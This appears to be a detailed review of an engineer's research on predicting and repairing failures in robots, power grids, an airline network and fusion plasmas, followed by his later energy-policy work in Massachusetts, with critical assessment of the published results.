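| Wind | Probability | Cost J | Probability × exp(J) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West gust | 0.01 | 6 | 4.03 | 51% |
| East gust | 0.02 | 5 | 2.97 | 37% |
| Calm | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 12% |

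A search for the highest cost returns only the west gust. A search for the best combination of likelihood and cost does too, because the west gust scores 4.03 and the east gust 2.97. The designer might then move the flight path west, closer to the other building, and make the east gust more dangerous. Ten independent samples from the failure distribution would miss the east gust only about 1% of the time, so the repair would almost certainly have to account for both gusts.

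Real problems have too many possible conditions to list in a table. The program instead moves through them step by step, using the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). From the current conditions y, it proposes

y′ = y + τ ∇log p(y | x) + random noise,

where τ sets the step size. The gradient pulls the search towards likely and costly conditions, and the noise lets it leave one peak and find another. The program then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that, over a long run, makes the search visit each region in proportion to its probability. The rule uses only ratios of probabilities, which is why the formulas above can leave out the constant of proportionality.

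As in the satellite work, the program alternates between designs and failures. It samples new designs against the current failures, picks the best, samples new failures against that design, and repeats. In most experiments, it kept ten candidate designs and ten failures at a time.

Dawson and Fan proved that, under certain conditions, the number of steps MALA needs grows only about as fast as the square of the number of variables. The theorem requires the prior to curve downwards more sharply than the cost can curve upwards, at least outside some central region. If a Gaussian prior satisfies this everywhere, the failure distribution has a single peak. If there are several peaks, the full bound in the appendix contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the central region's radius. The theorem therefore gives little assurance in the multi-peak case that motivated the method,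 so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

The main experiments covered teams of robots searching for others that hide, drones that must stay in radio contact in an uncertain wind, power networks with 14 and 57 nodes, and a system to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground. One baseline optimised the design against random conditions. The other ran a population of gradient searches for the worst conditions. It could find more than one peak, but each search stopped at the first one it reached.

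Dawson and Fan tested the final designs on 100,000 random conditions. On the drone and power problems, both baselines indicated that the design had overcome every predicted failure, but the random tests showed a long tail of bad outcomes. The sampling method predicted the worst outcomes accurately. Its power-grid designs were much more robust but cost more to run in good conditions, and optimising against random conditions sometimes gave a lower average cost. Compared with a version that used no gradients, MALA reached costs up to ten times lower and needed as few as half the iterations, though each simulation took two to three times as long.

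None of this proves that a repaired system has no failures left. Ten samples cannot cover every mode of a complicated system, and the long-run guarantee does not apply to a run that stops. The random tests can put an upper limit on the remaining failure rate, but only under the assumed conditions.

### A blackout and a bottle

In February 2021, winter storms caused failures across the Texas power grid and left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without electricity. In a November 2023 MIT News article, *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, Dawson said the disaster "made me wonder whether we could have predicted it beforehand". He hoped to use the grid's physics to find its weak points, then target them with upgrades and software fixes.

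According to MIT News, conventional searches of the simulated grids identified one power line as the most vulnerable. The sampling method found that if a second line failed too, the whole network could black out. Dawson called such combinations "hidden correlations in the system".

In the grid model, each line failed independently with a probability of 5%, so two particular lines would fail together 0.25% of the time. A storm can bring down many lines at once, which makes the joint risk much higher. The method can account for correlated failures if the user supplies a prior that includes them. Dawson and Fan listed the need to know this distribution as a notable limitation and proposed designing for a range of possible distributions.

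They also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. A neural network chose the height and force of each push from a camera's estimate of the bottle's size. The simulator modelled the bottle as a cylinder on a flat table, with uncertain mass, friction and centre of gravity. The original controller knocked the real bottle over, as the simulation had predicted, and the repaired one pushed it aside. Dawson told MIT News that the system "fails when we predict it will, and succeeds when we expect it to". The published evidence for this claim is a demonstration that doesn't include a success rate over repeated pushes.

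Dawson and Fan acknowledged that such a simple simulator would miss real failures and report false ones. It could miss a failure caused by a rough patch on the table catching the bottle's edge, and it could count a push as a failure when a change in friction, once the bottle starts to slide, would let the push succeed. They argued that a crude model can still find some problems early and make later hardware tests cheaper.

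Dawson expects that "the flavor of failures is going to shift" as people rely more on automated decisions, with fewer failures coming from mechanical faults inside a machine and more from the way those decisions interact with the physical world. Dawson also imagined turning the method into an app that engineers could download to test and tune their own systems.

### Robots with cameras

Gradients are harder to compute for a controller that steers by camera, because they must also pass through the image. When one car moves slightly in front of another, some pixels change colour abruptly, and such a jump has no useful derivative. For *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) wrote a simulator that draws its own images, using smoothed shapes to soften these jumps. It computes gradients through the drawing, the controller and the motion together. They tested it on cars on a highway and at an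 intersection, a drone among obstacles, and a robot gripper. The neural networks had 64,000 to 266,000 parameters.

RADIUM also changes the failure distribution. The exponential in the 2023 formula favours severe failures so strongly that a failure costing 20 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally likely one costing 10. Ten samples would almost never include the milder one. The new formula is

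p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−[J* − J(x, y)]₊),

where J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure and [·]₊ is, roughly, the positive part of the bracket. Beyond J*, extra severity adds little weight. With J* = 4 in the drone example, the east gust would get about twice as many samples as the west gust, in line with its higher probability.

On the camera tasks, an existing gradient-based adversary did no better than Learning to Collide, a black-box search, possibly because gradients are poor where objects hide one another. Dawson and colleagues achieved low failure rates both with and without gradients. They attribute the gradient version's advantage on some tasks to MALA's acceptance rule, which can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient. In one highway example, the repaired car became safer by giving up a risky overtaking manoeuvre, although its task was to overtake. Whether that is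 a good repair depends on how well the cost function balances safety against completing the task.

The team then moved the highway controller to a real car at one-tenth scale.

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated trials | Failures in 20 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

On the real car, the controller failed five times before the repair and once after it. If the repair had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 9% of the time, so the "5x" improvement in the abstract is a rough estimate. The original controller failed almost six times as often on the real car as in simulation, a difference too large to put down to luck. The simulator therefore found real failures and helped to fix them, but understated how common they were.

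Dawson and his coauthors said their method's main limitation was that it needed a sufficiently accurate simulator, and noted that theirs could not predict failures such as loose cables and dropped data packets. They argued that the noise in the sampling helps avoid designs that exploit quirks of the simulation. They also hoped to combine simulated searches with a few real tests.

### Correcting the simulator with real tests

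Fan's lab took up that last idea within months. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, studied a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block and a small racing car following a set line. They first searched for failures in simplified simulations, then ran the real machines in conditions the simulations had marked as safe, and used the results to correct their predictions. Simulation alone predicted failures with 11% accuracy for the arm and 36% for the car. With a few real runs, accuracy rose to 89% for the arm and 100% for the car. The arm's simulator left out the arm's own mechanics, so the low figures illustrate the risks of a rough model and do not measure Dawson's sampling method.

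In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) present a later version that estimates how closely the simulator's results track those of the real target and gives them less weight where the correlation is weak. It also favours conditions unlike those already tested. They cite Dawson and Fan's satellite and Bayesian papers as examples of efficient searches in simulation, but warn that such searches are sensitive to errors in the model. On a four-legged robot with a budget of 30 target tests, about 60% of the new method's tests revealed failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, a rival method. For the most severe failures, the figures were 20% and zero, though these averages come from only two repetitions.

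That comparison did not include RADIUM or the 2023 method, so it does not show which would find more failures with the same resources. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) question how far results from academic test systems carry over to industry. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, they note that demonstrations of failure-finding methods have relied almost entirely on simple academic driving software. RADIUM's highway and intersection tests fit that description. They applied two other methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. One uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sensor errors that lead to a collision, and the other trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce varied failures. They then grouped the failures into common types and found that a typical error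 pattern from a group could reproduce the failure in similar scenarios, which helps engineers look for the underlying flaw in the truck's perception.

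## Power grids, fusion and energy policy, 2023–2026

From 2023 Dawson applied the same ideas to power grids, an airline's network and a fusion machine, whose failures cost far more than a laboratory robot's. After the doctorate, Dawson went to work on energy policy for the state of Massachusetts.

### Running a grid that may lose lines

A grid operator makes a plan, called a dispatch, for how much power each station will generate and at what voltage. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to other lines, so a dispatch that is cheap on a normal day may leave voltages outside their safe limits. Engineers have worked for at least forty years on finding a cheap dispatch that remains safe after likely failures, a problem called security-constrained optimal power flow.

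Many existing methods protect only against the loss of a single line. Those that handle several failures at once tend to make the user choose the number beforehand. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, a paper for the North American Power Symposium (NAPS), let the program work out the number. For a dispatch x and a set of line failures y, they defined the risk-adjusted severity as

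S(x, y) + log p₀(y),

where S is the cost of generation plus a large penalty for breaking any limit, and p₀ is the prior probability of the failures. Suppose each line fails independently 5% of the time. Each extra failed line then lowers the second term by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so it raises the total only if it adds more than 2.9 to the severity. The formula is the logarithm of the failure distribution in Dawson and Fan's Bayesian paper, which means that the same gradient-guided sampler can search it.

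The more common approach pits a planner against an adversary, as Dawson and Fan had done for satellites, and it has the same weakness of searching only locally. They illustrate this with the curve x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x², which has a shallow valley at x = −0.54 and a deeper one at x = 0.92. A downhill search starting left of zero stops in the shallow valley. An adversary that gets stuck this way makes the dispatch look safer than it is. Adding adversaries doesn't remove the problem, because the planner can then tailor the dispatch to the failures they found.

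On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, adversarial optimization produced a dispatch that withstood all ten failures the adversary predicted. Dawson and Fan then tested it against a million random failures, and 17.7% were worse than any the adversary had predicted. When they used sampling instead, none of the million was worse than the predicted worst case. If the assumed failure probabilities are right, this means worse failures occur less than about three times in a million, with 95% confidence. The predicted worst case combined the complete loss of one line with the partial loss of another, which a check of single failures would have missed.

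As in the Bayesian paper, the safer dispatch cost more to run. The computation took 142 seconds for a 14-node grid and 1,438 seconds for a 57-node grid, about ten times as long for four times as many nodes. National grids have thousands of nodes, and Dawson and Fan left grids of practical size to future work.

On his website, Dawson credits this work with a tenfold cut in simulated power outages compared with the best existing methods. The paper's results roughly support this figure. Compared with the contest, sampling gave 9 times fewer failures with one line out, 7 times fewer with two or three out, and 11 times fewer with four out. Both dispatches faced the same million scenarios, so the overall reduction for one to four lines must lie between 7 and 11 times. But a "failure" here means a broken voltage or power limit, which need not leave any customer without electricity. The ratios also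 come only from the 14-node grid and a comparison with one type of method.

### Learning from a handful of failures

The grid program could generate as many failures as it needed, but investigators of a real breakdown have only the records of what happened, which may cover a few days or even seconds. Dawson's thesis includes a method for diagnosing failures from real data. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, a paper by Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), addresses the problem of working with such limited data.

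They distinguish between observations x, such as when flights left and landed, known context y, such as the timetable, and hidden causes z, such as how many spare aircraft each airport had. The aim is to learn which values of z are plausible given the records. To represent them, the team used a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple bell-curve noise into a more complicated distribution through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the program can calculate the probability density q(z) of any hidden cause. Training maximises the average of

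log p(x, z; y) − log q(z),

where p comes from a model of how the system works. The first term favours causes that explain the records, and the second stops the flow from settling on a single explanation when several would fit.

When there are very few failure records, a flexible network will overfit to their quirks. One standard remedy pulls the failure distribution towards the one learned from normal operation. The right strength is hard to know in advance: if the pull is too weak, the network still overfits, and if it is too strong, the learned failures look like normal operation. Another remedy trains separate networks on random resamples of the failure data and averages them. Dawson and his co-authors proved that, for an idealised model and sparse enough data, averaging more of these networks leads back to the original overfitted answer.

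Their own method, CALNF (calibrated normalizing flows), trains one network on both the normal and the failure data. It draws five random resamples of the failure data and gives each a label of five numbers, from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the last. Normal data get the label (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The program then searches for the label c that best fits the full set of failures, starting from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A penalty discourages the network from learning very different distributions for the five resamples.

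Using one network for both the failure and normal distributions helps prevent overfitting. If the network's output moves by at most L for each unit of change in the label, the distance between the two distributions is at most L‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the length of the label. The starting label has a length of 0.45, while the label for a single resample has a length of 1. However, the published algorithm continues to train the network's weights on the full failure set while it adjusts the label, so the full set influences far more than the label's five numbers.

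The hardest benchmark used real flights of an uncrewed aircraft. CALNF learned from ten normal flights and one in which a control surface had failed, and the team tested it on another failed flight. It scored 7.55 on a measure of fit where higher is better, compared with 6.65 for the averaged networks and 3.26 for the best version of the "pull towards normal" remedy. The other differences were smaller. On a two-dimensional toy example, the averaged networks did slightly better than CALNF, by a margin well within the variation between runs, although Dawson and colleagues write that CALNF beat the alternatives on every problem.

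They then applied the method to Southwest Airlines, which cancelled more than 16,000 flights in December 2022, disrupting travel for over two million passengers. Winter weather clearly contributed, but accounts differed on why the disruption spread so far. The pilots' union emphasised poor crew management, while journalists pointed to Southwest's practice of flying aircraft from city to city instead of through central hubs.

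The team built a model of queues at the airports and fitted it to public arrival and departure times. They trained the version for the four busiest airports, which had 24 hidden variables, on nine normal days and four disrupted days. The estimated delays in getting aircraft off the ground rose at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at warmer Las Vegas.

A larger version with ten airports suggested how the trouble spread. The distribution of aircraft looked normal on the first day, but over the next three days Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix fell increasingly short of aircraft. Las Vegas and Phoenix had mild weather, but nearly half the aircraft bound for them first passed through Denver or Midway. Dawson and colleagues suggest airlines could monitor aircraft reserves at such airports for early signs of trouble.

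This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Southwest's aircraft positions are not public, so the team could not check the inferred shortages. The model also had no separate variable for crews, which limits how well it can test the pilots' explanation. CALNF does not estimate how likely a similar crisis is, which an airline would need to know before paying for more spare aircraft.

### Shutting down a fusion plasma

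A tokamak uses magnets to hold a doughnut-shaped plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. If operators lose control while the plasma still has a lot of energy, the resulting "disruption" can damage the machine. They try to reduce the plasma's current and energy before that happens, in a process called a rampdown. But a rampdown can itself destabilise the plasma, and Chu (2025) reports in *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* that rampdowns have scraped and scarred the inside of some machines.

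Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, worked entirely in simulation. Their test case was SPARC, a tokamak that the MIT spinout Commonwealth Fusion Systems was developing. They started from the energy balance

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating − radiation,

where W is the stored energy and τ measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. Without heating or radiation, W would fall to 37% of its value after a time τ. Physicists cannot predict every quantity in such equations accurately, so the team combined known physics with a neural network and varied seven uncertain quantities at random. The physical structure let them train the model on only 336 simulated rampdowns, while earlier projects had often used more than 10,000 real ones.

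They used this model to train a reinforcement learning controller that reacts to the plasma as it changes. They also used it to search for a fixed plan, which gets no feedback and so has to work across the whole range of uncertain physics. According to the paper's author statement, Dawson developed the search algorithm and benchmarked the training environment. The algorithm is an evolutionary strategy that tries 256 variations of a plan, moves towards the ones that do best on average over random physics settings, and repeats this 250 times.

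In a more detailed simulator, the fixed plan stayed within most of its limits but clearly exceeded one towards the end. The reactive controller, which could make corrections as it ran, mostly avoided that violation. The advantage of a fixed plan is that engineers can inspect it before using it on an expensive machine.

In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Nature Communications, October 2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues applied the fixed-plan approach to a real tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. They trained the model on 311 past rampdowns. Only five of these, all incomplete, came from the high-performance conditions that a power plant would need. A neural network could adjust the standard formula for τ by no more than 25%, which kept the predictions close to known physics where data were scarce. The model could simulate about 10,000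 rampdowns per second on a single graphics processor.

The team again used an evolutionary strategy, this time to choose the plasma's current, shape and heating over time. The search penalised a plan for crossing a stability limit only if it did so in more than 5% of the simulated cases. Dawson's SCORA planner had also allowed a set level of risk, because a plan that must be safe in every imaginable case may be too slow to be useful.

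The unoptimised rampdown had disrupted at a current of about 80 kiloamperes (kA), and the goal was to get below 40 kA. The nine test runs, or "shots", went as follows.

| Shots, in order | Starting current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 kA | Reached the goal, then disrupted; revealed an old software fault |
| 2–3 | 140 kA | Used to track down the fault |
| 4 | 140 kA | Disrupted when the plasma became vertically unstable |
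| 5–7 | 140 kA | Ended at low current and energy |
| 8–9 | 170 kA | Ended at low current and energy |

The fourth shot failed because of a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall, which made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The team added random gap errors to the simulations and optimised the plan again. A later shot had similar errors but stayed stable. SCORA's 2023 version had made the same kind of change for robots, by planning for errors in following a path.

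Shots 8 and 9 were the strictest test of the model, because the team had no rampdown data at 170 kA and recorded its predictions beforehand. One shot mostly stayed within the predicted range. The other deviated further from the predictions after part of the heating failed and an instability appeared that the model didn't include, though it still ended safely.

The plasma ended with significantly less energy than in the five earlier high-performance rampdowns. The improvement in current was statistically significant only when the team left out the two debugging shots. Wang and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. They also retrained the model and changed the plan between shots, so the nine results do not measure the success rate of any one plan.

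The optimised plans were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with access to the fast simulator might have found similar ones. The simulator may therefore have mattered more than the search. They credit Allen Wang with leading the project and with the approach to modelling the plasma. Dawson and Oswin So worked with him on the reinforcement learning environments and methods, so Dawson contributed mainly to the planning.

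### Energy policy in Massachusetts

MIT REALM lists Dawson's next position after the doctorate as US Department of Energy "Energy Innovator Fellow". According to ORISE, an institute of the department, the fellowship funds recent graduates and early-career professionals to spend two years with a body such as a state energy office, utility or grid operator.

The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources hosted Dawson. The department's slides for a public meeting on 30 July 2025, *Technical Potential of Load Management in the Commonwealth*, list Dawson under the fellowship title as one of three people on its core team. The consultancy E3, which carried out the study, names the same three as the department's partners.

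Load management means cutting electricity use at the busiest hours or moving it to quieter ones. Utilities must build a grid that can meet the highest demand of the year, so lowering that peak saves money on equipment that would otherwise sit idle most of the time. One tool is a virtual power plant, which coordinates many small devices, such as home batteries and thermostats, so together they can do the job of a power station.

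The study estimates what is achievable by multiplying three shares: how much of a device's load can move, how many customers have the device, and how many of those customers take part. If water heaters could shift 80% of their load, half of homes had a suitable one, and 30% of those homes took part, the result would be 12%. Early results pointed to efficiency measures and electric car charging as the largest opportunities.

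In April 2026 the department published its findings and recommendations as *Peak Potential*. The report estimates that load management could cut the state's peak demand by 4.5 gigawatts in 2030, saving $0.95 billion a year, and by 13.8 gigawatts in 2050, saving $4.8 billion a year. These estimates assume that the state electrifies as fast as its climate plan requires and that many customers take part. The report's recommendations include cheaper off-peak electricity and programmes that control when cars charge. A month before publication, an executive order had required 3.5 gigawatts of new demand reduction by 2035, according to a deputy director at the department (Edington, 2026).

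The report also warns that badly designed programmes can create new peaks in demand, for example if every car in a neighbourhood starts charging the moment the cheap rate begins. In 2023, Dawson had told MIT News to expect similar failures from automated decisions.

On the website, Dawson describes having "developed the load management and virtual power plant strategy" for the department, using optimisation-based models of flexible demand. Dawson also worked with utilities, solar developers and public advocates to negotiate reforms to grid planning and to the process for connecting new renewable energy projects. A third entry describes a project at Marble Technologies, where Dawson led the three-month design and delivery of a robotic pick-and-place system for food processing. The entry is undated, so the project may have come before, during or after the fellowship.

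As of 5 January 2026, the website listed no current employer and had no statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or AI regulation. On 25 May 2026, REALM's alumni page still listed the fellowship as Dawson's next position, but that page records only the first job after the lab.

Dawson's stated purpose is to use robots against climate change, and Dawson counts power grids, buildings, and heating and air-conditioning systems as robots. A building's state includes its indoor temperature, and its controller decides when to heat or cool. The Massachusetts study assumes that homes with suitable thermostats can cool down early and move all of their air-conditioning load out of a two-hour summer peak, or 65% of it out of a four-hour one. In winter, it assumes they can move only 20% and 13% of their heating load out of two-hour and four-hour peaks, respectively.
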